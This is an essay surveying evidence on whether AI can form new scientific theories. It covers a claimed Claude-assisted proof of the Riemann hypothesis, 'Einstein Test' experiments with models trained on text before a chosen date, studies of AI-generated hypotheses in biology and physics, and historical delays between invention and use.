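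*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, by thezvi, quotes Alpöge's announcement, which describes how he and Claude divided the work. Alpöge had them work on combining two quite different ideas, one of which he called "already new and shocking", from a simplified "toy" version of the problem. He then steered the work to a setting where the same tricks might apply to the real problem. From there, he wrote, "Claude far outpaced me".

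The proof derives from Sergei Stepanov's argument for a version of the hypothesis in which polynomials replace whole numbers. His argument relies on the *multiplicity* of a polynomial's roots, which is the number of times each root occurs. A polynomial of degree 1,000 has at most 1,000 roots, if a root that occurs ten times counts as ten. Anyone who can build such a polynomial with a tenfold root at every point of interest has therefore shown that there are at most 100 of those points.

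Whole numbers have no obvious equivalent, and Alpöge compared looking for one to trying to differentiate them. He and Claude imitated multiplicity with a chain of *theta lifts*, operations that turn one highly symmetric function into another of a different kind. For a sum over the primes up to *X*, Claude suggested a chain of √*X* lifts. Alpöge thought this one-line suggestion would make other mathematicians fall out of their chairs, and he said there had been tens of such moments. He also admitted that he had not mastered all the mathematics Claude had used. According to Hindustan Times, he warned that his own summary of those parts "might make zero sense".

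Because Alpöge chose the strategy, the proof is a poor test of what AI can do alone. But Claude found much of what made the strategy work, including steps that surprised an expert who already knew the plan, which suggests that it did more than fill in the details of a person's ideas.

### Whether the proof contains a new theory

Many mathematicians had expected that proving the Riemann hypothesis would require new theories. In a March interview that Understanding AI quotes, Terence Tao said someone would have to either create a new type of mathematics or discover an unknown connection between two areas. As late as October, he was suggesting that people and AI might prove it by 2050.

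Maynard said it was too early to tell how much of the proof was deep theory building and how much relied on existing techniques. At first glance, Keating thought it used "completely different ingredients" from the quasi-Riemann result. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, who helped check the code, said mathematicians knew the proof was correct but did not know what it was.

On November 25, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic used Claude to cut the proof of the Riemann hypothesis from over 17 million lines to about 76,000, and published a more readable version of about 300,000. The original was more than 200 times as long as it needed to be, so its length is a poor measure of the depth of its ideas. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo has explained the core of the argument in 15 steps, according to Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %*. His account connects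 the distribution of primes with theta functions, elliptic curves, and complex multiplication, a symmetry that some of those curves have. One central idea is to construct objects that are highly divisible but cannot be very large.

Those two properties conflict. For example, a whole number that is divisible by 1,024 and smaller than 1,024 can only be zero. Divisibility here seems to serve the same purpose as repeated roots in Stepanov's argument. If so, the proof looks more like Tao's second possibility, a new connection between known areas, because elliptic curves, complex multiplication, theta functions and Stepanov's method were all already known.

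But it is too soon to rely on this reading. Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026) notes that Rubinstein's longer exposition, which he wrote with help from several AI models, was still incomplete at 265 pages because some intermediate results lacked proofs that researchers could readily follow. The new mathematics, if there is any, may be in those results. The chain of theta lifts is also hard to classify. Theta lifts existed before, but using √*X* of them as a substitute for multiplicity might one day count as a new concept, as Kolmogorov and Sinai's redefinition of entropy did.

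The proof has done well on Gowers's test so far, but it has not passed. It surprised experts, and others began to extend it within days. On November 29 the company Axiom Math announced a version for the zeta functions of some further number fields, with code that assumes three published theorems. Nobody can yet say that the method seems natural in hindsight, though Alpöge expects that it will. He has called his code "full of garbage", and he argues that the hypothesis "should be easy" once mathematicians look at it in the right way. If he is right, the theory that makes it easy may still have to be built.

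Frank Calegari of the University of Chicago, borrowing an image from Litt, has compared the proof to a book in a library that holds every possible book. In Calegari's account, Alpöge found the right book but did not write it in the usual sense. The comparison shows how far search can reach, but it cannot distinguish recombination from new theory, because a library of every possible book also contains every possible theory. The claim that all discoveries are combinations has the same weakness.

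The claim that creativity will hold mathematics back is weaker if the proof only combines existing ideas, and also if it contains a new concept that Claude formed. In the first case, the most famous problem in mathematics did not need the new theory that many experts expected, and recombination can solve much harder problems than they thought. In the second, AI can form new theories. The claim would stand only if the decisive new concept was Alpöge's. Even then, the work that remained after he chose the approach took weeks, when unaided mathematicians might have needed years.

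As AI solves harder problems by recombining known results, a solved problem becomes weaker evidence that AI can build theories. A year ago, a proof of the Riemann hypothesis would have seemed good evidence of a new theory, but mathematicians would now have to examine the proof to find out whether it contained one. Even harder problems will not necessarily settle the question, since models may solve those with known tools too.

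Theory building also includes inventing concepts, which lists of open problems don't measure. Before anyone had the concept of negative numbers, a calculator could not have subtracted three from two, and nobody could have posed that concept as a problem to solve. In the AI proofs whose ideas mathematicians have been able to trace, people chose the question and already had the concepts needed to state it. Better evidence that AI can invent concepts would be a definition that a model introduced without being asked and that mathematicians then used in problems unrelated to the original. Mathematicians took decades to use Galois's ideas this way, but they may not need as long this time, since the Riemann proof was reduced from 17 million lines to a 15-step outline in less than two weeks.

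## Testing models that know nothing after a chosen date

It takes time to learn whether a concept that an AI invents today will matter, but scientists already know which old discoveries did. In February 2026, at a summit in New Delhi, Demis Hassabis proposed training a model only on knowledge available up to 1911 to see whether it could find general relativity, as Einstein did by 1915. Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO* reports that he offered this "Einstein Test" as a sign of true artificial general intelligence, a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities.

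The test relies on a *training cutoff*, the date of the latest text in a model's training data. If nobody had found the answer by that date, the model cannot retrieve it. Today's models were all trained on text about relativity, and telling them to ignore it does not remove what they learned.

### Questioning a model that has read the answer

In *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026), researchers gave a modern model pairs of rival explanations and asked which one reinterpreted the facts. They then disguised the cases by renaming every quantity, with or without the statistics on how well each explanation fitted the data. Guessing would be right half the time:

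| Rival explanations | Real names | Disguised | Disguised, no statistics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Einstein's relativity or Lorentz's ether | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Quasicrystals or ordinary twinned crystals | 100% | 50% | 42% |
| Dark energy or gray dust in space | 67% | 42% | 50% |
| Two cases made up for the test | 83% | 25% | 38% |
| All five | 87% | 48% | 53% |

With the names hidden, the model did no better than chance overall. Relativity was the exception because the expression 1/√(1 − *v*²) is recognizable whatever the symbols are called. The researchers concluded that the model seemed to be recalling the answers rather than judging the explanations. But its accuracy also fell on the two made-up cases, which have no history to recall, so losing meaningful words probably explains part of the drop.

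An earlier experiment, published by Amy Ding and Shibo Li in 2025, had the same difficulty. ChatGPT-4 worked in a simulated genetics laboratory on a task based on the work of François Jacob and Jacques Monod, who won a Nobel Prize for finding out how some genes switch others on and off. Ding and Li concluded that the model could make only incremental discoveries, because it did not form original hypotheses or notice anomalous results, and that it was overconfident about its findings.

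Genetics textbooks describe Jacob and Monod's answer, so ChatGPT-4's training data certainly included it. If the model had succeeded, it might only have been recalling that answer. Its failure is more informative, but training on the textbook account could also have hurt its performance by leading it to fit the simulated results to that account. The study is now mainly of historical interest, since OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023 and its successors have solved problems far beyond its ability.

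### Machina Mirabilis

Michael Hla, an independent researcher, tried a version of the Einstein Test with an earlier cutoff. For his Machina Mirabilis project, he trained GPT-1900, a model with about 3.3 billion parameters (adjustable connection strengths), on text from before 1900. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) reports that he then trained it to follow instructions using answers written by modern language models. Hla hoped it would arrive at quantum mechanics and both of Einstein's theories of relativity. He gave it Einstein's elevator thought experiment and descriptions of puzzling observations, such as the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal.

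张, a reporter for China's *Science and Technology Daily*, writes that the model mostly failed and tended to imitate the language of old physics texts without understanding how the phenomena were related. Its best answer about the photoelectric effect was that light breaks up into many independent pulses. This sounds close to Einstein's 1905 proposal that light comes in packets, now called photons.

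Einstein's proposal went further by making the energy of each packet proportional to the light's frequency. Freeing an electron from sodium takes about 2.3 electronvolts. A packet of blue light carries about 2.8, which is enough, but a packet of red light carries about 1.8, so red light can't free an electron however bright it is. None of this follows from "pulses" alone. The model may also have picked up that wording from discussions of the physicist George Stokes's theory, which in the 1890s explained X-rays as a rapid succession of independent pulses in the ether.

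If Zahavy is right that thinking of the experiment was the hardest part, the elevator prompt gives a model a lot of help in concluding that gravity and acceleration are equivalent. Prompts about observations also give it some help, because someone who knows the answer chose the observations from everything physicists had measured by then.

GPT-1900 was also a very weak model. Luo and colleagues, who built a model of their own called TypewriterLM, gave several models multiple-choice science questions for schoolchildren:

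| Model | Text ends | Parameters | Easier questions | Harder questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 3.3 billion | 36.7% | 23.9% |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.2 billion | 43.3% | 27.9% |
| talkie | 1930 | 13 billion | 55.8% | 35.6% |
| GPT-2 XL | 2019 | 1.6 billion | 50.8% | 28.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | 2025 | 4 billion | 77.4% | 51.6% |

Random guessing among four answers would score about 25%, so GPT-1900 did no better than chance on the harder questions. Modern wording accounts for some of the gap between GPT-1900 and Qwen3-4B. When Luo and colleagues rewrote a different test, about everyday situations, in 1800s prose, GPT-1900's score rose from 32.3% to 36.0% and Qwen3-4B's fell from 66.2% to 54.0%. Still, a model as weak as GPT-1900 would probably have failed Hla's test even if language models can form new theories.

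### Talkie

Talkie, which has 13 billion parameters, was the largest of these "vintage" models when it came out in April 2026. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (*Introducing talkie*, 2026) trained it on 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of English text from before 1931, including books, newspapers, scientific journals and patents.

The first test measured how surprising nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events were to the model. A word to which the model gives a probability of 1/8 adds 3 bits of surprise, because 2³ = 8. The score is the number of bits per byte of text. Surprise rose for events after 1930, most sharply for those in the 1950s and 1960s, and then leveled off. This shows that the cutoff had an effect, but the score is a poor measure of foresight, because a word like "Sputnik" would raise it even if the model had predicted satellites.

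When asked directly about the future, talkie gave poor forecasts. The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks* reports that it predicted that a second world war was unlikely and that steamships would take ten days between London and New York in 2026. The fastest liners already crossed the Atlantic in about five days in 1929. Much of a model's training text can be far older than its cutoff, so a model with a 1930 cutoff may reason more like someone from several decades earlier.

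Levine and colleagues also proposed testing whether such models could arrive at later inventions and discoveries, such as those in Igor Sikorsky's 1935 helicopter patent, Alan Turing's 1936 paper on computation and Chester Carlson's 1942 photocopying patent. They ran a simpler test of this kind by giving vintage models a few example programs in Python, a modern programming language, and asking for new ones. With 100 attempts at each problem, the models solved a few problems. Every correct program was either one line long or a small change to an example. For example, when given a program that encoded a message by shifting each letter five places forward, talkie wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus.

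This success was tiny, but no text from 1930 contained the answer. The model had to connect an unfamiliar notation with the idea of undoing an operation, which is recombination. Vintage models improved slowly on the programming test as they got larger, but they still did far worse than models trained on web text that includes code.

To separate the effect of old text from the effect of size, the team trained a "modern twin" on modern text, with the same design and amount of computing. Talkie did about as well as its twin on basic language and arithmetic but worse on knowledge, even when the test left out questions that would have made no sense in 1930. Badly scanned text may explain part of the gap. With the same amount of computing, models trained on text from conventional scanning software reached only 30% of the performance of models trained on human transcriptions. Simple cleaning of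 the scanned text raised this to about 70%.

### How later knowledge gets in

Talkie's training data were supposed to stop at the end of 1930, but the model could name Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936 and list some of his laws. Its answers also referred to the United Nations and the division of Germany after the Second World War. Later text can slip into the training data when a book from 1925 carries a preface from 1960, or when a library records the wrong date. Luo and colleagues traced one of TypewriterLM's leaks, about the Civil Rights Act of 1964, to a series of volumes that the catalog had filed under the year the series began.

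Later training can add modern knowledge too. Levine and colleagues used old etiquette manuals and cookbooks to teach talkie to answer questions, but then used a modern Claude model to grade its replies. After this training, an earlier version of talkie wrote in numbered lists like those on modern websites.

The leaks Luo and colleagues measured seem small. Talkie showed some knowledge of only 0.9% of 1,025 events after its cutoff, and GPT-1900 of 0.2% of 1,246. But talkie showed such knowledge of only 53.3% of events before its cutoff, and GPT-1900 of only 13.5%, so a model can be trained on text about an event and still be unable to answer questions on it. A single passage about curved space could also ruin a test on relativity while hardly changing these percentages. Before relying on a successful rediscovery, researchers would have to search the training text for the discovery itself.

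### What a pass or a failure would show

The 1911 cutoff is too late to test the step that Zahavy says language models cannot make. Einstein had published the equivalence principle in his 1907 review, and he used it again in a 1911 paper on the bending of light. A model that read both and found the final equations would have done something extraordinary, but it would have started from Einstein's principle. Testing whether a model could find the principle itself would require training text that ends before the 1907 review.

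虎嗅网's *Google DeepMind CEO测试AI创造力* (2026) describes a version of the test in which a model with a 1901 cutoff has to come up with special relativity. The article predicts that the model would fail because it would learn what counts as reasonable from old texts, which assumed that time is the same for everyone. But Henri Poincaré had already questioned that assumption in 1898, when he asked what it means to say that two distant events happen at the same time. A model trained on Poincaré's essay would find the question in its training data and would only need to work out how much followed from it.

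Poincaré wrote in French, Einstein published in German, and most work on the geometry that general relativity needed was in German, French or Italian. TypewriterLM and talkie were trained mainly on English text. If such a model failed the test, the reason might be that its training data lacked the relevant papers.

A model that failed the Einstein Test would have done no worse than almost every physicist working in 1911. There were perhaps a thousand or more of them, and only Einstein found general relativity independently. David Hilbert came close, but only after Einstein had lectured on the problem in Göttingen. The physicists who would have failed the test still made most of the discoveries of their time.

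The number of attempts also affects the result. If a model had a 1% chance of finding the theory in each attempt, it would have about a 10% chance of finding it in ten attempts and about a 63% chance in a hundred. But nearly all the answers would be wrong, and a judge who already knows relativity could easily pick out a right one, which nobody could have done in 1911. A fair test would therefore make the model, or another with the same cutoff, choose its best answer before anyone compares it with history.

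If a model with no knowledge after a chosen date rediscovered a later theory, that would refute the claim that language models are structurally incapable of forming new theories, but it would not show that discovery is about to speed up. *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* (2026) considers the possibility that AI could rediscover old theories but produce no comparable advances in physics today. The remaining theories might be too complex, or no experiment might be able to test them, as people who think testing limits the speed of discovery would expect.

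### Recent cutoffs and artificial worlds

More recent cutoffs would solve several of these problems. Modern text is plentiful and needs no scanning. Researchers have trained families of models with a different cutoff for each year from 2000 to 2024, mostly to test financial forecasts. According to Luo and colleagues, the largest has 4 billion parameters, which is still very small. Levine and colleagues estimate that more than a trillion tokens of historical text exist, enough to train a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT, but leading models passed that level in 2023.

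A series of models could also show when an idea became possible to find. For example, Dario Amodei thinks people could have developed the gene-editing tool CRISPR much earlier. To test this, researchers could train otherwise identical models on text up to 2006, 2008, 2010 and 2012, and ask each for new ways to edit genes. If the 2008 model picked out CRISPR as a promising tool, the idea was available about four years before Jennifer Doudna, Emmanuelle Charpentier and their colleagues published it. If no model did so until certain experiments were published, the delay came from testing. Repeating this for many discoveries would give a much better estimate of how much time AI could save than one attempt at relativity would.

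The strongest models have training cutoffs too, so researchers can test them on discoveries made since. But the real cutoff may differ from the one a developer reports, and nobody yet knows which recent discoveries will matter. *SciGame* (2026) tried part of this idea by comparing the explanations GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra gave on scientific tasks made public at different times. The results suggested that the strongest models could handle material they had not seen in training.

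Some tasks in the same tests used altered laws, so that remembering the real law would not help. By the looser of two measures of success, GPT-6 Astra solved over 95% of the tasks at the first step, whether the laws were real or altered. A good explanation was not enough to meet the stricter measure. On one set of altered tasks, GPT-5.6 Terra scored 0.815 for its explanations but met that measure only 1.4% of the time.

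Artificial worlds are a stricter test, because no text describes them and a model cannot retrieve the answer. In *Unsatz* (2026), AI agents run experiments on computer-generated systems and must work out both the form of the equations and the numbers in them. The best of nine models solved 48 of 80 worlds. Even agents that identified a system's hidden parts often wrote inadequate equations for them. They also accepted changes that fitted the existing data better without testing those changes where they might fail. The worlds are small, and their designers built them from familiar mathematics. Solving them is good evidence that a model can explore a new system, but weaker evidence that it could invent a concept the worlds' designers did not already have.

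## AI-generated ideas in the natural and social sciences

Researchers usually ask scientists to judge how good AI's ideas are in fields like biology and sociology, because a new hypothesis there can't be checked by a computer, as a mathematical proof can, or against known laws, as in an artificial world. *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science* (Bao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) is the largest study of this kind.

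### What 6,749 scientists thought of AI's ideas

The team collected 121,640 preprints (papers posted online before peer review) from after 2023, mostly in biology and medicine, with some in social science and chemistry. A language model extracted the puzzle each paper addressed, the background, and the authors' hypotheses. The team discarded any background that revealed the hypotheses. Then 26 models proposed hypotheses using only the puzzle and background.

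Each author received five of these hypotheses, chosen to be as different as possible, and rated how novel, feasible and probable each one was and how willing they would be to adopt it. 6,749 scientists returned 25,139 sets of ratings.

Nineteen of the models were ordinary chat models, which answer straight away, and they tended to propose much the same hypotheses for a given paper. Five were reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. Their hypotheses differed more from one another, from those of the chat models and from the authors' own. The other two were agents that could also search the web.

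Scientists seldom proposed null hypotheses, and every model proposed them even less often. A null hypothesis states that something makes no difference, for example that starting school later does not improve grades. Bao and colleagues blame the training data, because scientists rarely publish null results and often don't write them up at all.

When scientists decided whether to adopt an idea, they cared most about whether it was likely to be true. On a nine-point scale, each extra point for probability was associated with a 0.31 increase in willingness to adopt, compared with 0.13 for feasibility and 0.12 for novelty. Scientists also preferred ideas that resembled their own. Senior scientists were less willing than junior scientists to adopt AI's ideas, even though both groups rated the ideas' quality about the same.

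These preferences could slow discovery even if AI had excellent ideas, because a new theory often looks improbable at first. Replacing the human judges with AI would not have helped much. The AI judges' ratings had a correlation of at most 0.35 with the scientists' ratings, so they explained at most about 12% of the variation. A small model that the team trained on the scientists' ratings did better. In 69% of pairs of biology ideas, it picked the one that the scientist had rated more novel.

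Bao and colleagues also analyzed almost 39 million papers in medicine and social science from 2010 to 2025. The share of abstracts that reported no null results had been falling, but it rose after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, especially in medicine, where scientists use AI more. The range of topics in medicine widened and then narrowed. These changes are weak evidence of an effect of ChatGPT, because many papers from 2023 report studies that began before its release, and medical research was also changing as the COVID-19 pandemic receded.

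The paper's title overstates its results. "Diverge" is a fair criticism of the chat models, but the reasoning models did diverge, and the team found no robust difference between their range and that of human scientists. "Negate" has better support, although the models did propose some null hypotheses, if less often than people did, and nobody had asked for them. "Contemporary" is out of date, since all five reasoning models date from the first half of 2025 or earlier. The paper is also listed as *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, which is closer to the results, although software, not the scientists, counted the null hypotheses.

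### Ideas before and after someone tries them

The scientists in that study rated only AI's ideas, so their ratings cannot show whether people would have done better. Chenglei Si, Diyi Yang and Tatsunori Hashimoto of Stanford University had compared AI's ideas with people's in 2024, in *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* They recruited more than 100 language-processing researchers. Some wrote research proposals, and others rated those proposals and AI's without knowing which were which. AI's proposals averaged 5.64 out of 10 for novelty, and the experts' averaged 4.84.

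In *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (2025), the same three researchers tested whether the advantage lasted once the ideas were carried out. They randomly assigned each of 43 researchers a proposal from either AI or an expert. Each researcher spent over 100 hours carrying out the proposal and wrote a short paper, which others reviewed. Scores fell further for AI's ideas than for the experts' on every measure, including novelty. AI's ideas lost their lead, and the experts' ideas scored higher on several measures.

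With only 43 projects, the experiment can't reliably show whose ideas were better in the end. It does show that a proposal's novelty score is a poor guide to how good the project will be. Both experiments are now mainly of historical interest, because the AI ideas came from a model released in 2024.

Later work explained part of AI's early lead. In *All That Glitters is Not Novel* (2025), Tarun Gupta and Danish Pruthi asked experts to look for the sources of 50 AI-written research proposals. The experts judged that 24% paraphrased existing work or borrowed heavily from it.

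In *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (2026), Si and other colleagues then had a program test AI's ideas for training language models, and AI used the results to propose better ones. After ten rounds, it had cut the time needed to train a small model to a set standard from 35.9 minutes to 19.7. So AI can move from plausible ideas to ones that work when tests are quick, though few experiments outside computing give results in minutes.

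### Three hypotheses that held up in the laboratory

Several AI-generated hypotheses have passed slower tests, in living cells. How original they were depends on what scientists had already published.

In February 2025 Google described a system called AI co-scientist, in which several copies of a language model propose, criticize and rank hypotheses. José Penadés and his colleagues at Imperial College London asked it how certain pieces of parasitic DNA spread among many species of bacteria. They had already found the answer in experiments but not published it. The DNA sits in a protein shell that picks up tails from different viruses, and each kind of tail lets it enter different bacteria. After two days, the system ranked this explanation first.

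*New Scientist* later reported that the researchers had given the system a paper they published in 2023, which described how these pieces of DNA take tails from viruses. The system still had to infer that tails from different viruses would explain why the DNA is found in such a wide range of bacteria, but this was recombination of existing knowledge and a much smaller step than the first reports suggested.

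Robin, a system from the research organization FutureHouse, looked for treatments for dry age-related macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness. It suggested helping a layer of cells behind the retina to clear away debris, and proposed drugs that might do this. People ran the experiments, Robin analyzed the results, and in a second round it proposed ripasudil, which had the intended effect on cells in a dish. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (Bisht, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) counts this among the field's achievements but notes that people still specified the problem and decided what would count as success. Doctors in Japan already prescribed ripasudil for glaucoma, and biologists already used related drugs to grow the same kind of cell, but FutureHouse said nobody had proposed ripasudil for this disease before.

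In October 2025, researchers at Google and Yale reported on a language model trained on data about gene activity in single cells. They used it to look for a drug that would make tumors more visible to the immune system, but only where a weak immune signal was already present. The model simulated the effects of more than 4,000 drugs and picked silmitasertib. In human cells that were not in the model's training data, silmitasertib combined with a low dose of the immune protein interferon raised the display of markers that make cells visible to the immune system by about 50%. Doctors had already tested silmitasertib against cancer, and biologists knew that the enzyme it blocks affects the immune system. According to Google, no published work had reported that blocking the enzyme had this effect.

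All three hypotheses joined known parts, much as Swanson's fish oil hypothesis did, and none needed a new theory. They show that AI can find useful links in biology, but not how often, because developers have little reason to publicize failed hypotheses. It will still take years to establish whether the two drugs work in patients.

### New combinations and new terms in papers that use AI

A few successes cannot show whether AI generally makes research more original. *Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (Ding, Lawson and Shapira, 2026) examined this question across 1.1 million papers from 2004 to 2024, about 62% of which used AI in the research itself.

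They measured two kinds of novelty. A paper makes a highly novel combination if it is among the top 10% in its field for unusual pairs of cited journals. It introduces a new object of study if its title or abstract contains a phrase that no earlier paper used and at least one later paper repeats. For example, a paper that applied image recognition software to cells might make a new combination, while the first paper to mention "quasicrystals" would have introduced a new object.

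The table shows how much more likely papers with AI were to be novel in each way, after Ding and colleagues had allowed for differences such as field, year and number of authors:

| How the paper used AI | Highly novel combination | New phrase |
|---|---|---|
| Any use | +16.1 percentage points | +5.0 points |
| Applied an existing AI method | +19.1 | +2.3 |
| Adapted AI to a problem in its field | +12.0 | +10.2 |
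| Developed new AI methods | +10.3 | +7.3 |

The pattern seems to support the view that AI is better at recombining existing knowledge than at forming new concepts. But Ding and colleagues warn that the results in the first column may be partly, perhaps largely, mechanical. A biologist who uses image recognition has to cite both computer science and biology, so the paper scores as an unusual combination even if the biology is routine.

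The result in the second column is also fragile. Before any adjustment, papers with AI were slightly less likely to introduce a new phrase (20.6%, compared with 22.4% for the others), so the gain of 5.0 points depends on how the researchers adjusted for other differences. A new phrase may also be only the name of a new algorithm.

Neither result shows that AI caused the novelty. Scientists who adopt AI early may be more adventurous or better funded, and journals may have favored papers that used it. In most of these papers, people supplied the ideas and used AI to analyze data. Ding and colleagues could not tell when scientists had used a chatbot to think of a hypothesis. Their study is therefore better evidence about how AI tools have spread than about whether AI can form a new theory.

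### An attempt at quantum gravity

Theoretical physics offers a more direct test, because physicists agree that they need a theory they don't yet have. General relativity leaves out quantum mechanics, the theory of matter on the smallest scales. When physicists apply the usual quantum methods to gravity, some of the answers are infinite.

By 2026, AI was solving hard problems within existing theories. In February, a model proposed a formula for how gluons, the particles that bind the nucleus of an atom together, can interact, and a second model proved it in 12 hours. The physicist Andrew Strominger, who chose the problem, said in Harvard Gazette's *Can a chatbot be a co-author?* (2026) that he had briefly felt he was "working with a creative person". That autumn, GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of 50 problems based on physicists' unpublished results. *GPT-6-Astra решила 49 из 50 задач по теоретической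 физике* (2026) notes that the problems tested known methods, not the ability to make a fundamentally new discovery.

A much more ambitious preprint appeared on November 25. *An algebraic quantization of gravity from the null cone* (Chandrasekaran, 2026) proposes a quantum theory of gravity in empty space. Chandrasekaran, who works at both Stanford and OpenAI, used about 400 million input and output tokens with GPT-6 Astra over several months.

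A null cone is the surface that a flash of light traces through space and time. Chandrasekaran describes the gravity inside a region enclosed by two null cones, using data on the region's boundary. He first solves some of Einstein's equations on the boundary, which leaves only quantities that can vary freely, and then turns those quantities into quantum ones. He gets a finite answer for the creation and annihilation of a pair of gravitons, the hypothetical particles of gravity, where the usual method gives an infinite one.

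The usual method treats the strength of gravity, *G*, as small and calculates one term at a time. This can give an infinite answer when the true one is finite, as a simpler formula shows. The area under the curve 1/((1 + *x*)(1 + *Gx*)), for all *x* above zero, is about 4.65 when *G* is 0.01. But the first term of the expansion in *G* is 1/(1 + *x*), and the area under that curve is infinite. Chandrasekaran avoids the infinity by adding everything up before expanding. He also recovers the known formula for the entropy of a black hole and, at low energies, Einstein's equations with a first quantum correction.

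Physicists were mostly unimpressed. Oppenheim (2026), in *Has AI come for quantum gravity?*, calls it the work of a serious physicist that "doesn't even come close" to a quantum theory of gravity. He objects to the whole strategy of starting from a classical theory and making its quantities quantum. The order in which two quantities are multiplied matters in quantum physics but not in classical physics, so one classical theory can lead to several quantum theories. None of them is guaranteed to reproduce general relativity on large scales.

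The Russian technology site iXBT reports that a critic obtained a more detailed list of objections by having a group of Claude agents compare the preprint with 21 known problems of this approach. The agents concluded that it solved one minor problem, sidestepped seven, assumed solutions to six and did not address the other seven. The critic had not checked every detail of their work, but thought the main objections were sound. One of these is that the preprint's proof that a region has only finitely many states seems to assume part of what it is meant to prove.

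Peter Woit, a mathematician at Columbia University, called the preprint "worthless slop" in the comments under his blog post *The Shepherds Release the Flock*. When a reader objected that it was clearly written, he replied that he had seen thousands of similar claims about quantum gravity fail, and asked why anyone should spend time on this one. That is a reasonable argument from the base rate, but it doesn't address this particular theory. Woit thought a long AI-written proof might be worth reading if it had passed a check in Lean.

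The physicist Nirmalya Kajuri said that calculations on this scale would once have taken years, according to Rzeczpospolita's *Naukowcy łamali sobie głowę niemal 100 lat. „Ostateczny Święty Graal fizyki” odnaleziony*. In the same article, the astrophysicist Hontas Farmer complains that the preprint makes no testable predictions and overlaps with ideas already in print. The complaint about overlap has some basis. In July, *Quantization of Gravity on Null Hypersurfaces* (2026) had also started from data on surfaces traced by light, though it used an approximate method that Chandrasekaran avoids.

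The preprint is therefore a poor example of AI forming a new theory, even if its calculations are right. It extends a research program that people began decades ago, and a person probably chose the direction. In an October talk about a different project, Chandrasekaran said that the scientist picks the question, sets the physical assumptions and judges which answers matter, while AI agents develop the calculations and explore alternatives (Exame, *Pesquisador da OpenAI usa GPT-6 Astra para propor teoria da gravidade quântica*, 2026).

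An earlier case shows that it can be hard even to agree whether an AI idea in physics is any good. *Physics Letters B* published an article by the physicist Steve Hsu based on an idea from GPT-5. *Theoretical Physics Slop* recounts that Oppenheim concluded the idea was wrong. In *AI's First Physics Paper*, Kajuri took Oppenheim's objections seriously but thought the central idea "neat", and would have been impressed if a graduate student had come up with it.

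### Many users, similar ideas

AI could also reduce the variety of ideas that scientists try. If thousands of laboratories ask similar models the same question, they may get much the same answers. Bisht and colleagues tested 12 leading models from four providers on tasks in two natural sciences and found that the models' hypotheses converged. In their 2024 experiment, Si, Yang and Hashimoto asked one model for 4,000 ideas on each topic, and only about 200 per topic were distinct.

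Bisht and colleagues attribute much of the problem to post-training, because the people who rate answers tend to prefer familiar ones. Having other AI agents criticize the ideas does not solve this, because the critics can only choose among ideas the model has already produced. Switching to another company's model may not help much either. Bao and colleagues found no evidence that models from the same company were more alike than models from different companies.

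Changing how a model's answers are sampled can widen their range. In *Verbalized Sampling* (2025), Jiayi Zhang and colleagues asked models for several answers at once, with an estimate of how probable each was. In creative writing, the output was 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as when they asked for a single answer. Developers can also change the training. In *Diverse Preference Optimization* (2025), Jack Lanchantin and colleagues rewarded models for answers that were both good and rare, and got more varied stories without a loss of quality. The reasoning models in Bao's study also had a greater range, which is further evidence that the narrowing is not a fixed property of language models.

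But more variety in stories does not guarantee more good hypotheses, and some kinds of training make a model's ideas less varied. When Si and colleagues rewarded a model for ideas that worked in their automated tests, its average idea improved but its best ideas did not, because the model converged on a few simple ones. Rewarding a model for ideas that scientists like could have a similar effect, since scientists prefer ideas that are probable and close to their own.

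Records of failed experiments might help more, because they contain information that published papers leave out. Bisht and colleagues cite a 2016 study in which chemists trained a model on unpublished failures as well as successes. The model was then better than experienced chemists at choosing conditions for making new crystals.

How much the narrowing matters also depends on whether laboratories coordinate. Suppose a model can generate 200 distinct ideas on a topic, and 100 laboratories each test ten of them at random. They would cover nearly all 200, but would run 1,000 tests, about five per idea. Some repetition helps check the results, but the rest would waste scarce laboratory time. Bisht and colleagues propose a central register of AI-generated hypotheses so that each laboratory could see what the others were already testing.

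## How long major inventions took and where the time went

Choosing and testing hypotheses takes only part of the time between an idea and something people can use. Researchers have been measuring this whole delay since the 1930s, and most of their averages are measured in decades. People who expect a slow take-off can treat these averages as a *base rate*, a record of how often or how quickly something happened in comparable past cases. If major inventions usually took 30 years, a forecast that AI will deliver them in three needs very good evidence.

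How strong this argument is depends on what happened during the 30 years. AI could save the years people spent looking for an idea, but it might save fewer of the years they spent waiting for a clinical trial, a better pump or a willing investor.

### Delays that researchers have measured

The sociologist S. C. Gilfillan traced important inventions back to the first time anyone thought of them. *Innovation Without the Word* (Godin, 2010) quotes his averages from 1935: 176 years from the first thought to a working machine or a patent, then 24 years to the first practical use, 14 to commercial success and 12 to important use. The last three steps add up to 50 years, which Gilfillan also gave as the time from the first serious work to important use.

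In *Invention and Innovation in the Petroleum Refining Industry*, the economist John Enos (1962) measured a much shorter stretch for 35 products and processes, from the steam engine to nylon. He counted the years from when someone conceived the product in roughly the form companies later sold to its first commercial use. The average was 13.6 years, but the median was 8. Three slow cases, the fluorescent lamp (79 years), the gyrocompass (56) and the mechanical cotton picker (53), account for 39% of the total years.

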